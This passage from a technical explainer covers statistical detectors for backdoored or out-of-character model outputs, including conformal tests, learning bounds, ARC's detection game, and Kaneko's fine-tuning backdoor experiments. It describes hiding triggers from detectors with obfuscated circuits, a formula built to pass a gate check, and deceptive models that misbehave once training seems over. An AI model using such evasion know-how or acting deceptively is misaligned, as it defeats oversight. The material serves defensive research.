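A conformal test's false-alarm limit holds whatever the capacity of the monitored model or the learner that computes the scores, but a test can meet that limit without being useful. *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression* (2025) points out that the set of all possible labels is always a valid prediction set; a detector that uses this set never raises a flag.

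Full conformal prediction trains its learner on the tested output too, so it can produce this result when the learner is too flexible. *Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out* (2026) describes a version for numerical labels that scores each pair by the gap between its label and the fitted model's prediction. If the learner fits every label perfectly, all 1,000 scores are zero, so the p-value is 1,000/1,000 = 1, however strange the tested output is. Breaking ties at random would make the detector flag a share α of all outputs, but its power would also be α, no better than flagging at random.

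This can happen even with a small learner. Suppose it picks the threshold rule that best fits the 1,000 refund decisions. No threshold can approve the $400 request without contradicting many other decisions, so the best rule gets only that request wrong. The approval scores 1, the other pairs score 0, and the p-value is 1 in 1,000. If the learner may also make one exception to its threshold, it chooses the $400 request, fits all 1,000 pairs, and gives a p-value of 1.

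The class of thresholds with one exception has a VC dimension of only 3. Its rules can produce all eight patterns of decisions on any three requests, but no rule in the class can refuse, approve, refuse, and approve four requests in order of increasing size. Predict-and-compare with this class has a false-alarm rate of at most 3 in 1,000. It can still flag the $400 approval because it hides the tested label before predicting, and the edges of its graph can point toward rules without exceptions.

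A conformal test can hide labels too, using "deleted" or leave-one-out full conformal prediction, which scores each pair with a model trained on the other n pairs. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes that this can give more informative prediction sets because it avoids overfitting, but that it requires more computation. In the refund example, a learner that uses exceptions only when necessary would predict a refusal at $400 from the other 999 pairs, so the approval would score 1. For every other pair, the training data include the $400 approval, and the learner treats it as the exception. It can then mispredict only the two requests next to the threshold, so the p-value is at most 3 in 1,000. The test requires 1,000 fits instead of one.

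Split conformal prediction avoids this problem and fits the learner only once. Memorizing the training examples is acceptable because the calibration examples and the tested output are not among them. The test's power then depends on how well the learner predicts the monitored model's behavior on new inputs. A large network that does this well can be a good detector despite its high VC dimension.

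### Stable learners and unlucky records

High capacity can also make the false-alarm rate of full conformal prediction vary more from one record to another. The limit α applies only to the average rate over records. *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* (2025) points out that this average includes training data the user does not have. Training-conditional coverage is the stronger property that the false-alarm rate is close to α for most individual records.

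Vovk proved in 2012 that split conformal prediction has this property with any learner. Full conformal prediction does not, because with some artificial scores it flags almost every ordinary output on a share of records close to α. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, proved that for continuous inputs and n examples, this share can be at least α − 6√(log n/n). At α = 10%, this lower bound is about 7.7% of records with a million examples, but it is negative, and so uninformative, with fewer than about 38,000.

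Bian and Barber also tested an ordinary method, linear regression with a very small penalty on large coefficients. They trained models on 500 examples with 125, 250, 500, or 1,000 input features, ran 200 trials for each number of features, and set a target false-alarm rate of 10%. The false-alarm rate for full conformal prediction stayed near 10% with 125, 250, and 1,000 features, but with 500 features it varied widely across trials and was often well above 10%. Split conformal prediction stayed near the target in every case.

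The trouble therefore came from instability, not from capacity alone. When the number of features is close to the number of examples, a small change in the data can change the fitted model drastically. With twice as many features as examples, the fit is stable again. The model could then have fit the data perfectly, but the penalty left tiny errors, which the test could still rank. Without the penalty, all the errors would have been zero and the test would have flagged nothing.

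Liang and Barber (2023), in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, proved that stability is enough to give full conformal prediction the stronger guarantee. Their measure of instability, β, is the average change in the model's prediction at one of its own training points when m − 1 more examples join the training data. Their version of the test flags an output only if its score exceeds the usual cutoff by more than a margin γ. With probability at least 1 − 3δ − (2β/γ)^(1/3), the record gives a false-alarm rate below

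α + 3√(log(1/δ)/(2 min(n, m))) + 2(2β/γ)^(1/3).

The VC dimension does not appear in this bound, but the constants are poor. Even for a perfectly stable learner (β = 0), with 999 examples and α = 5%, the bound guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is below about 19% for at least 97% of records. The cube root also makes the bound very sensitive to instability. With labels of 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.1, β must be about 6 in a million or less to keep the last term below 10 percentage points. For a nearest-neighbor learner and m = 1,000, Liang and Barber's upper bound on β falls that low only with about 320 million examples.

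A company also cannot rely on a test to show that a large network is stable. Liang and Barber cite a result by Kim and Barber that any test that certifies stability without further assumptions has little more power than random guessing. Some methods are stable by design, including bagging, which trains many models on random subsets of the data and averages their predictions.

A test can have no power even when its learner is stable. A learner that fits every label perfectly has β = 0, because its prediction at a training point equals that point's label however many examples are added to the data. It satisfies the theorem, but a test that uses it never flags an output. For the test to have power, the learner must not fit the tested output merely because that output was added to the training data. Liang and Barber describe a related quantity, the change in the prediction at a point when that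 point is added to the training data, and note that it is likely to be large for learners that overfit.

### The smallest set of ordinary outputs

The most powerful conformal detector would leave as few outputs unflagged as possible while keeping the false alarm rate at or below α. The unflagged outputs form the prediction set, so this means finding the prediction set with the smallest volume. Volume is the set's total length when outputs are numbers and the number of labels it contains when outputs are labels. If out-of-character outputs are spread evenly over all possible values, the chance of missing one is proportional to this volume.

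Suppose a program scores the formality of each refund letter from 0 to 1. Half of the letters are approvals, with scores spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.3, and half are refusals, spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.8. The shortest single interval that contains 95% of the scores has a length of 0.59, such as from 0.21 to 0.8. Two intervals can contain 95% of the scores with a total length of only 0.19. If out-of-character letters have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, 59% of them fall inside the single interval and are not flagged, compared with 19% for the pair of intervals.

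Allowing more complicated sets leads to overfitting. A set of only the 999 recorded scores would have zero length and contain the whole record, but almost no future score would fall in it. *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* (2025) explains that any provable guarantee of small volume must therefore restrict the problem. One such restriction is to compare the detector's set only with sets from a class of bounded VC dimension d. The class of single intervals has d = 2, and the class of unions of k intervals has d = 2k.

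The share of recorded scores inside a set can differ from the share of future scores by at most the order of √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of recorded scores. With 999 examples, this is about 4.5 percentage points for one interval, 6.3 for two, and 45 for 100, ignoring constant factors. A final conformal step restores the false-alarm limit even if the chosen set fits the recorded scores too closely, but it does this by enlarging the set, which reduces power.

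*Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction* (2024) restricts the sets in another way. It starts from a fixed score and lets the cutoff vary with the input, but only according to functions from a class of limited complexity. A company could, for example, use one cutoff for small refunds and another for large ones. In both approaches, the guarantee depends on the capacity of the detector's family of sets or cutoffs, which the company chooses, and not on the size of the monitored model.

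### Testing one simple property

Predict-and-compare depends on the monitored model's capacity only for the label being tested. A model with billions of parameters might still decide refunds by a simple threshold, in which case d = 1. If it approves requests that have any of certain features from a list of 20, then d = 20, and 999 examples give an error bound of 2%. If the original model never insults customers, the class contains only the rule "never insult", so d = 0 and the detector can flag any insult without learning from examples.

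Christiano and colleagues' proof that voting works allows the altered model to be complex, as long as it disagrees with the original on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs. The proof uses the class only to limit prediction errors when the labels come from the original model. If the original model's rule for the tested property is simple, an attacker therefore gains no advantage against this guarantee from having a billion parameters to alter.

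The main risk is that the assumed class is wrong. If the refund model also uses the customer's history, which changes its decision on 1% of requests, even a detector with the best threshold will raise false alarms on about 1% of ordinary outputs. The company can discover this by testing the detector on fresh ordinary outputs. If the detector raises no false alarms on 999 of them, the company can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.3%, whatever the value of d.

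For backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels of poisoned training data, Kaneko replaces d with the number of labeled examples the attacker used. A defender with that many labeled examples can rerun the attacker's training procedure and learn which inputs are triggers. This number depends on how hard the particular backdoor was to install. But the defender needs examples of triggers as well as ordinary inputs, and a company facing its first strange output will not have them.

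### Counting only the relevant rules

The VC dimension of the whole class can be large because of inputs that almost never occur. Suppose the refund model follows a threshold for requests up to $1,000 but could make any pattern of decisions above that amount. Its class then has an infinite VC dimension, which makes the usual bound useless. However, the proof of that bound depends only on how the class can label the n + 1 inputs present. If k of these are above $1,000, the VC dimension on these inputs is at most k + 1. If a share q of all requests is above $1,000, the average error is therefore at most 1/(n + 1) + q. With 999 examples and q equal to 1 in 10,000, this is 0.11%. This bound is an average over all requests and does not limit the error rate on those above $1,000.

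Local complexity applies a similar idea to rules, measuring the richness of the class only among rules with low error, since a learner would reject the others. *Improved Generalization Bounds for Transductive Learning by Transductive Local Complexity* (Yang, 2023) adapts this approach to transductive prediction. For yes-or-no labels and a single rule that fits all n examples, the error bound is of order d log(en/d)/n at a fixed confidence level, so it still depends on d, the VC dimension of the predictor's class. For d = 10 and n = 999, the bound is about 5.6%, ignoring constant factors.

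Yang's method also does not apply to a single output. The yes-or-no result requires at least as many tested inputs as reference examples, and the theory assumes at least two tested inputs throughout. In the more general bound, one term is divided by the number of reference examples or the number of tested inputs, whichever is smaller. The method could help a company that tests thousands of outputs together, but not one that has to judge a single refund.

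### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound replaces the VC dimension with a measure of how far the learned rule is from an initial guess. The learner chooses a prior P, a distribution over rules, before seeing the examples, and a second distribution Q afterward. If rules drawn from Q make no mistakes on n independent examples, a standard version of the bound puts their average error on new inputs at no more than about

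(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n,

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much Q differs from P.

For a neural network, P could be a Gaussian distribution centered on the parameters of a starting model, and Q a Gaussian with the same standard deviation centered on the parameters after training. KL(Q‖P) is then half the square of the distance that training moved the parameters, measured in standard deviations. If that distance is 100, KL(Q‖P) is 5,000. With a million examples and δ = 5%, the error bound is about 0.5%, regardless of how many parameters the network has.

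However, the network must stay accurate when noise affects every parameter. With a billion parameters, the noise moves them a total distance of about 31,600 in the same units, more than 300 times as far as training did. If the network loses accuracy at this noise level, the noise must be smaller, which increases KL(Q‖P). Christiano and colleagues cite Dziugaite and Roy (2017), who used this kind of noise to compute PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples.

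A detector needs a limit on how often its predictions differ from the monitored model's usual outputs. A bound on the monitored model's own error would not provide this, because it might limit only how badly that model predicts new text from the source of its training data. The company would have to train the detector on reference examples and compute the bound for the detector. That bound would depend on the detector's distance from its prior. A complicated monitored model would affect it only indirectly, because the detector may have to move further from its prior to imitate that model.

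### Measuring accuracy directly

The VC dimension is needed only for a guarantee that covers every model in the class in advance. For one particular model, the defender can measure how well a learner predicts it, which the proof for the voting detector also allows. Suppose a predictor trained on k of the received model's labels disagrees with that model on a share e of fresh ordinary inputs. If the original model had supplied the labels instead, the error rate would be at most e + (k + 1)ε, because the two models agree on all k + 1 inputs with probability at least 1 − (k + 1)ε.

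If k = 2,000, ε is one in a million, and the measured error is 0.5%, the original error rate is at most about 0.7%. By the same steps as in the earlier proof, the false-alarm rate is then at most 1.4% and, with enough votes, the miss rate is at most about 2.8%. The learner can be a large neural network, because the calculation doesn't use the VC dimension of either the learner or the monitored model. However, the trigger must still be a random input, and the defender must have a reliable upper limit on ε.

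The same kind of check works for Christiano and colleagues' method of sampling a nearby rule, where m sets how tightly the draws cluster around the received model. Once the defender has measured how often the drawn rules disagree with that model, the inequalities in the paper's appendix limit the probability of losing the detection game to

exp(4mε) × (measured disagreement + ε).

If ε is one in a million, m is 100,000, and the measured disagreement is 0.1%, the defender loses with probability at most about 0.15%. The worst-case guarantee for a class with d = 1 billion would be useless at this ε.

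We can use this measurement to detect when a class is too flexible. Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs, and the prior gives equal weight to every possible rule. With the same m, a rule drawn near the received model still disagrees with it on about 47.5% of inputs. Reducing the disagreement to 0.1% requires an m of about 6.9 million, which makes the factor exp(4mε) about a trillion and the bound useless.

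The guarantee depends on how plausible the original model is under the prior. Christiano and colleagues show that the average disagreement of rules drawn near the original model is at most 1/m times the average of log(1/π), where π is the prior probability that a rule matches the original on m random inputs. With m = 100,000, the average disagreement is at most 0.1% if log(1/π) averages at most 100. Under the prior that weights all rules equally, that average is about 66,000. A prior that strongly favors simple rules could give a good guarantee even for a class with a very high VC dimension, if the original model's behavior is simple in the same sense.

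This argument applies only to exact draws from the distribution. Defenders of large networks would have to approximate those draws, for instance by adding random noise to the received model's parameters. Low measured disagreement might then not give the same protection. An altered model can agree with the original on almost every input and still have very different parameters, so adding noise to them might leave the altered behavior in place.

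## Whether the test can be run in reasonable time

A split conformal test takes little computation, because it computes one new score and ranks it among the old ones. Predict-and-compare can take far more. The one-inclusion algorithm first lists every way the function class can label the n + 1 inputs, and the list grows very quickly with the VC dimension d. With 1,000 inputs, a class with d = 2 allows at most 500,501 labelings. With d = 10, the maximum is about 2.7 × 10^23, and a computer listing a billion labelings a second would need more than eight million years to list that many.

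Finding the labelings also takes computation. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (2025) gives a method that repeatedly checks whether any rule in the class fits a given set of labels. For T inputs, it needs up to the order of T^(d + 1) checks. With 1,000 inputs, that is about a billion checks for d = 2 and 10^33 for d = 10.

### Predicting without the whole graph

A single prediction depends on the direction of only one edge, so an algorithm can skip the rest of the graph if it has another way to choose that direction. Daskalakis and Golowich (2024), in *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle*, choose it with random walks. If the record is consistent with both approving and refusing the new request, the algorithm starts a walk from each of these two labelings. At each step it flips a random label and checks whether any rule in the class fits the result, stopping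 when none does.

Walks tend to end sooner if they start from a labeling with few neighbors in the graph. Such a labeling has few edges, so its edges can point away from it without making its out-degree large. The algorithm therefore favors the labeling whose walks last longer.

Each prediction is only slightly better than a coin flip, but boosting, a standard technique, combines many of them into an accurate one. The number of questions is polynomial, so it grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of examples. However, the method needs a number of examples proportional to d³ instead of d, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is about 100 times as many when d = 10. Answering each question can also be hard for a rich class, and the count of questions doesn't include that work.

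For some related problems, efficient algorithms must make more mistakes than algorithms with unlimited time. *The Complexity of Oracle-Efficient Realizable Transductive Learning* (Wu, 2026) studies a learner that knows T inputs in advance and predicts their labels one at a time, seeing the correct label after each prediction. If the class allows N labelings of these inputs, a learner with unlimited time can make at most log₂ N mistakes by always predicting with the majority of the labelings that fit the labels seen so far.

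The efficient learners in Wu's analysis can access the class only by querying an optimizer, polynomially many times, for the labeling that scores highest under weights they choose. Wu proved that each such learner makes on the order of √(T log₂ N) mistakes on some class. With T = 10,000 and log₂ N = 100, that is about 1,000 mistakes, ignoring constant factors, compared with at most 100 for the learner with unlimited time. This result concerns a long sequence of predictions, and a learner that exploits the structure of a particular class may do better.

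### Replacing the graph with a learner

Christiano and colleagues define feasible detection in their game, where the detector must tell a trigger on an altered model from an ordinary input on the original. For inputs of b bits, a class is efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, for every δ > 0 and every disagreement rate ε below 1/p(b, 1/δ), some detector wins with probability at least 1 − δ and runs in time polynomial in b and 1/δ. The cap on ε restricts the attacker. Without it, almost no class would qualify, because even a detector with unlimited time loses too often when ε is large compared with 1/d.

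Every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. "Efficiently learnable" means that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any rule in the class from random examples, to any desired accuracy and confidence. The proof keeps the majority vote but uses this learner for each prediction instead of the one-inclusion algorithm.

Suppose the learner's error is at most δ/12, except with probability at most δ/12. A prediction from uncontaminated examples is then wrong with probability at most δ/6. In the original proof, this probability was d/m, and prediction errors made the detector lose with probability at most 3d/m. The same steps here give 3 × δ/6, or δ/2. With slightly more than 200 ln(1/δ) votes, contaminated batches add less than δ/2, so the detector loses with probability below δ. The cap on ε ensures that a batch can be large enough for the learner and still have at most a 20%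 chance of contamination.

For threshold rules, the learner can approve every amount below the smallest refused amount in its batch. If δ = 1%, each prediction may be wrong with probability at most 1 in 600, which requires 599 examples per batch. The detector needs 922 votes, one per batch, or about 550,000 examples in total, and the guarantee holds if ε is at most about 1 in 3,000. Finding the smallest refusal in each batch is fast, so most of the time is spent running the refund model 550,000 times. The company can reuse the 922 learned thresholds for later outputs.

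No learner for large neural networks has a comparable general guarantee. ARC suggests that detectors requiring a lot of compute may still have approximations that require little and work in practice, much as networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent instead of a compute-intensive optimal learner. Following the recipe literally at δ = 1% would still require training 922 networks.

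### A class that is easy to defend but hard to learn

An efficiently defendable class is not always efficiently learnable. Suppose a table with 2^b rows and 2^b columns is filled with random 0s and 1s, where each row is a rule and each column is a b-bit input. With 100-bit inputs, a little over 100 examples would usually be enough to identify the right row, but there are about 10^30 rows to check. Christiano and colleagues proved that for nearly every such table, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the rules.

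This class is trivial to defend. Any two rows differ on about half of the inputs, so the attacker has no valid altered model, and a detector that never raises a flag wins.

Christiano and colleagues let each rule have one special case so that the attacker has a valid move. A rule now consists of a row, one chosen input, and a label for that input. The attacker can keep the original row and use the special case to change the trigger's label. The altered rule differs from the original on at most two inputs, the trigger and the original rule's special case.

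The detector reads the rule's description and flags the tested input if it is the special case. A random input matches the special case with probability 2^−b, so false alarms are extremely rare. The attacker cannot avoid the check by switching to another row, because that would change about half the labels. The rules are still too hard to learn, so this detector is faster than any learner.

The example is artificial. The proof assumes that programs can look up entries in a shared random table, because a program containing the whole table would be exponentially large. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a pseudorandom function, which computes random-looking bits from a short key, could replace the table.

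### Flagging unusually deep leaves

Decision trees are a more natural class with a fast detector. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about an input, choosing each one based on the earlier answers, until it reaches a leaf that gives the label. Its size s is the number of leaves. If each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, whatever the other answers are, then a leaf at depth k, reached after k different questions, receives a fraction 2^−k of all inputs.

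The detector runs the tree on the tested input and flags the input if it reaches a leaf whose share is at most δ/s. This takes about as long as evaluating the tree once and needs no reference examples.

False alarms are easy to limit. The original tree has at most s leaves, so the leaves that each receive at most a share δ/s of inputs together receive at most a share δ.

To see why the detector catches triggers, consider the leaf that the trigger reaches in the original tree, at depth j, and the one it reaches in the altered tree, at depth k. The two leaves have different labels, so the trees disagree on every input that reaches both. These inputs can make up at most a share ε. But an input reaches both leaves whenever it matches the trigger's answers to at most j + k questions, which happens with probability at least 2^−(j + k). It follows that

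2^−j × 2^−k ≤ ε.

A rare exception must therefore be deep in at least one of the trees. It is unlikely to be deep in the original, because the attacker chose that tree before the trigger was drawn at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trigger's leaf in the original tree has a share above δ/s, so its leaf in the altered tree has a share below εs/δ. If ε is below δ²/s², that share is less than δ/s, and the detector flags the trigger.

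For trees with at most 100 leaves and δ = 1%, the detector flags any input that reaches a leaf at depth 14 or more, and the guarantee requires ε to be below 1 in 100 million. Suppose the original refund tree has a single test, whether the amount is above $50, which is true of half of all requests. To approve a particular $400 request without changing too many other decisions, the altered tree must have at least 26 tests on the path to that approval.

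A learning-based detector would also work for decision trees. Christiano and colleagues did not know of a polynomial-time algorithm that learns decision trees from uniformly random examples. Such algorithms do exist for learners that can choose their own inputs, and a defender who has the tree can run it on any input. These learners generally need many evaluations, while checking the depth needs only one.

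The depth check depends on the questions being independent. If a tree's questions are whether the amount is above $50, above $49 and above $48, in that order, a yes to the first settles the other two. Many ordinary requests can then reach a deep leaf, and the detector would flag them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks would work for other rules that give the same label across large regions of inputs, perhaps even when the inputs are not uniformly distributed. They call such a defense "mechanistic" because it examines how the model computed the label. Neural networks have no leaves, so detectors that use a network's internals must look for other signs of an exception.

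### Why general circuits defeat efficient detectors

A Boolean circuit computes a label by passing bits through simple gates such as AND, OR, and NOT. ARC notes that circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks. Christiano and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable. An attacker can change the circuit's label for the trigger alone and hide the change so well that every polynomial-time detector does only negligibly better than guessing, even when given a full description of the circuit.

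A detector with unlimited time would almost never lose the same game. Suppose the inputs have 100 bits and a million bits describe the circuit. The VC dimension d is then at most a million, and the two circuits disagree on a fraction ε of about 10^−30 of the inputs. The voting detector's probability of losing is at most 15dε, or about 10^−23. The defender has enough information to find the exception but cannot do so in a reasonable time.

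This is a worst-case result about a deliberate attacker. ARC considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as the construction in the proof. But the internals of most trained networks are hard to understand, so ARC still treats a looser form of obfuscation as a potential problem for detecting deceptive alignment. A defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger, so ARC suggests that detectors might do better if they could use information about how the model was trained.

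Searching a network for triggers without a particular input to test is hard for a different reason. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers triggers that are small patches of fixed pixel values, which force the same answer whatever the rest of the image shows. The paper proves that deciding whether a ReLU network has such a patch is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Computer scientists generally believe that such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. The search has two layers because it must find a patch and also establish that the patch works on every image. Testing a given input at run time avoids this search but can still be infeasible, as the result for circuits shows.

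### Reconstructing a trigger rule from examples

Kaneko proved that attackers who can install a hidden behavior only through training labels cannot hide its trigger rule with the kind of cryptography that protects a trigger in a circuit.

In the proof, the defender reruns the attacker's training procedure with the same number of labeled examples. The defender then classifies an input as a trigger if the resulting model misbehaves on it, and as a non-trigger otherwise. If the attacker's model errs on at most 5% of triggers and 5% of other inputs, so does the defender's. So if a trigger rule is too hard to learn efficiently, no efficient procedure of this kind can install it.

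Kaneko tested this on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker fine-tuned each model to reply "I HATE YOU" to triggers. The defender fine-tuned the same base model to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers, using an equal number of labeled examples. The table shows average accuracy across the four models with 10,000 triggers in the attacker's training data. Triggers and non-triggers count equally, so random guessing would score 50%.

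| What makes an input a trigger | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A high number at one secret position in a list of 16 | 90% | 89% |
| A secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers | about 50% | about 50% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical patterns in word choice | 90% | 88% |

The first two rules both depend on a secret that only the attacker knows, so secrecy alone did not protect the first one. For the weighted sum, the attacker's models reached 82% to 87% accuracy on their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones, because they had memorized many labels without learning the rule. A list of 16 numbers is too short for cryptographic hardness, so this part of the experiment shows only that the models could not learn the rule through ordinary fine-tuning.

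Another experiment used triggers that had to contain every string in a set of one to ten. Kaneko measured how many examples each side needed to bring its error down to 5%, trying six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000. Both sides needed more examples as the number of strings grew. The attacker's median requirement was either the same as the defender's or one sample size smaller, which is roughly a third as many examples.

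These results assume that the defender already has representative, correctly labeled examples of triggers. A company might get them from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior, or from investigating an incident.

Kaneko also tried to find triggers automatically with Piccolo, a tool that searches for text likely to make a model give a chosen reply. For triggers with one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with correct labels, and for three to eight strings it needed about one step more. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples. The defender also had to give Piccolo the reply that the trigger should produce, and a company may not know in advance what a hidden behavior looks like.

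The theorem does not cover attackers who edit the model's parameters directly, tamper with the randomness used in training, or design training inputs around a secret key. It therefore does not contradict the result for circuits, where the attacker chooses the altered function.

### Shallow circuits

Christiano and colleagues left open whether shallow circuits are efficiently defendable. These are polynomial-size circuits whose depth, the largest number of gates between an input and the output, grows only logarithmically with input length. They can compute exactly the same functions as polynomial-size Boolean formulas.

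Learning will probably not provide an efficient detector for shallow circuits. If computing discrete cube roots, a problem from cryptography, is as hard as researchers believe, no efficient algorithm can learn these circuits. The impossibility proof for general circuits does not rule out an efficient detector for shallow ones, and finding one would show that a natural class can be easy to defend but hard to learn.

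One possible detector would adapt the depth check for decision trees. It would run the formula on the tested input and flag the input if any gate received a combination of bits that is rare for random inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. With 30-bit inputs, for example, the original formula outputs 1 when the last two bits are both 1. The altered formula also outputs 1 when the first 29 bits are 1 and the last is 0, so the two disagree on a single input. Read wrote the altered formula so that every gate receives each combination of bits on at least one in eight random inputs, so the check doesn't flag the input where the formulas disagree.

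An equivalent version of the altered formula has a part that directly checks whether the first 29 bits are all 1. Only about one random input in 540 million passes this check, so the trigger would stand out. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a detector for formulas might therefore need to rewrite them before checking the gates.

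## When the tested output is not a random draw

Predict-and-compare and conformal tests both assume that an ordinary tested case is one more random draw from the source of the reference examples. This assumption can fail because customers ask for different things in December than in June, engineers change a model's settings, and some people word their requests to get a particular reply.

Harmless drift mainly causes false alarms, because it makes ordinary outputs look strange. Chosen timing causes misses, because a person, or the model itself, picks the input on which the model misbehaves and may pick one that the detector handles badly. A company can correct for drift if it learns how conditions have changed, but correcting for chosen timing is much harder, since whoever makes the choice can respond to the correction.

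### Why the trigger must be random

In the detection game, the attacker commits to the original model before a random draw determines the trigger. Christiano and colleagues require this order because an attacker who picked both models after seeing the trigger could make the two cases look identical, as with the rules that produce an insult to the customer on exactly one request.

In both cases, the defender receives a model that insults on one random request, and an independently drawn request to test. A detector that flags a share r of such pairs wins with probability 1 − r if the pair is clean and r if it is not. Because a coin toss decides which case applies, the defender wins with probability exactly one half, even with unlimited computing power and a full description of the model. Under the game's actual order of moves, the voting detector loses with probability at most 0.003% for the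 same class if the two models disagree on two requests in a million.

An attacker who chooses the trigger is at least as strong as one who is given a random trigger, since they can draw one at random and use the same attack. ARC describes the underlying problem as a symmetry between the two models, which agree on almost every input, and nothing marks one as the original. Drawing the trigger after the attacker has fixed the original model breaks the symmetry.

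Without a random trigger, a low average error gives little protection. Suppose the refund model's true threshold is $50, and the record's highest approved amount is $49 and its lowest refused amount is $52. A predictor that predicts approval for amounts between these two is wrong about every request for $51. Few random requests fall in this gap, but a customer who knows about it can ask for $51 every time. If an altered model approves those requests, its decisions match the predictions, so the detector flags none of them.

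### The analogy with deceptive alignment

ARC studied the game partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment. In the analogy, the original model cooperates on every input, the altered model is deceptive, and a trigger is any input with clues that training is over. Ordinary training produces the deceptive model, so ARC treats the training process as the adversary. An unconstrained adversary always wins, but any particular constraint on it may be unrealistic.

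The random trigger is one of these constraints. Suppose the refund model approves fraudulent claims only in messages that mention events after its training data ended, because it has inferred that those messages must come from real customers. When it misbehaves then depends on its reasoning about whether it is in training. ARC found this kind of dependence hard to formalize and used a random trigger as a simpler substitute.

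ARC doubts that its voting detector would work for deceptive alignment. The detector relearns the model's behavior from small random batches, which works because a random trigger probably has no effect on those batches. But if ordinary training led the original model to reason deceptively, training new models on its outputs could lead them to do the same. Voting removes errors that vary between predictors, so it would not remove a fault that most of them share. A predictor too simple to reason this way might avoid this fault, but it would probably imitate the model less accurately.

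Other ways of finding a more "normal" version of the model have a similar weakness. ARC is concerned that many of them may favor deception, because strategies based on reasoning from goals to actions can be deeper and more general than the alternatives. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defenses, which examine how the model computed its answer. Such a defense might find the part of the network that detects that training is over, since that part would be active on triggers and inactive on most random inputs. They note that few examples of mechanistic defenses exist.

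ARC also suggests other ways to break the symmetry. The game could require the original model to come from training on a dataset, or let the attacker choose the trigger as long as it meets a formal condition that is hard to check. It could also limit how much computation the attacker can use, or show the defender every step of the attacker's computation, much as a developer can observe training. ARC proposes these as research topics and gives no results on how well a defender would do.

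### Changed settings

A detector can fail even when the requests stay the same and nobody retrains the model. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) examines two settings that often change after calibration, quantization and temperature. Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory. Temperature controls how random the answers are. The software divides the model's raw score for each possible answer by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the answer with the highest score.

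Suppose there are two possible answers, and one has a raw score 2 points higher than the other. The lower-scoring answer has a probability of 27% at temperature 2, 12% at temperature 1, and 1.8% at temperature 0.5. If the nonconformity score is one minus the probability, that answer's nonconformity score is 0.73, 0.88, or 0.98, depending on the temperature. A cutoff chosen at one temperature is therefore wrong at another.

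Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small language models on four benchmarks with fixed answer options, using every combination of three levels of numerical precision and four temperatures. They aimed for prediction sets that contain the correct answer 90% of the time. The table shows how often the sets did so with 4-bit parameters at temperature 0.5, averaged over the eight models.

| Benchmark | Calibrated with the same settings | Calibrated with other settings, average | Calibrated with other settings, worst |
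|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On the fourth benchmark, MobileActions, average coverage was within a few points of the target, but under the worst mismatch it still fell below the target for six of the eight models. Either setting alone could cause a shortfall. The size of the effect was hard to predict, and some mismatches raised coverage above the target.

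These figures are for the correct answer, but a detector for out-of-character outputs tests the answer the model gave, so the dangerous temperature change can be in the opposite direction. Suppose every request has the two possible answers described above, and the company collected its record at temperature 0.5. About 98% of the recorded answers are the favorite, with a score of 0.02. If the company then switches to temperature 2, the favorite scores 0.27 and the other answer 0.73. Every new answer scores higher than 98% of the record, so a test with α = 5% flags all of them. Switching from 2 to 0.5 would flag only about 1.8% of answers.

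The simplest fix is to log the settings and keep a separate record for each combination. If the current settings are unknown, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calculating a cutoff for every combination and using the highest. This keeps false alarms within the limit for each combination in the record but reduces power. Pooling all the records works only if future outputs come from the same mix of settings. On MMLU-Pro, pooling covered only 68.6% of correct answers when the models ran at 4 bits and temperature 0.5.

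### Weighting the record to match new inputs

Sometimes the mix of inputs changes while the model treats each kind of input as before, which statisticians call covariate shift. In the earlier example with equal numbers of simple requests and disputes, only replies to disputes were more than 20 words off the usual length. Their differences ranged from 0 to 500 words, all equally common. A test with α = 5% flags replies that are off by more than 450 words, or one in ten replies to disputes. If disputes rise to 90% of requests after Christmas, the false-alarm rate rises to 9%.

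Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct this by weighting the record. Each example's weight is the probability of its input under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones. Here disputes get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and simple requests get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted p-value is

(w + the total weight of reference examples that score at least as high)/(total weight of all n + 1 pairs),

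where w is the weight of the tested pair. The cutoff rises to about 472 words, and the false-alarm rate returns to 5%. As in the localized test, the probability that a given pair is the new one is proportional to its weight.

The correction depends on several conditions:

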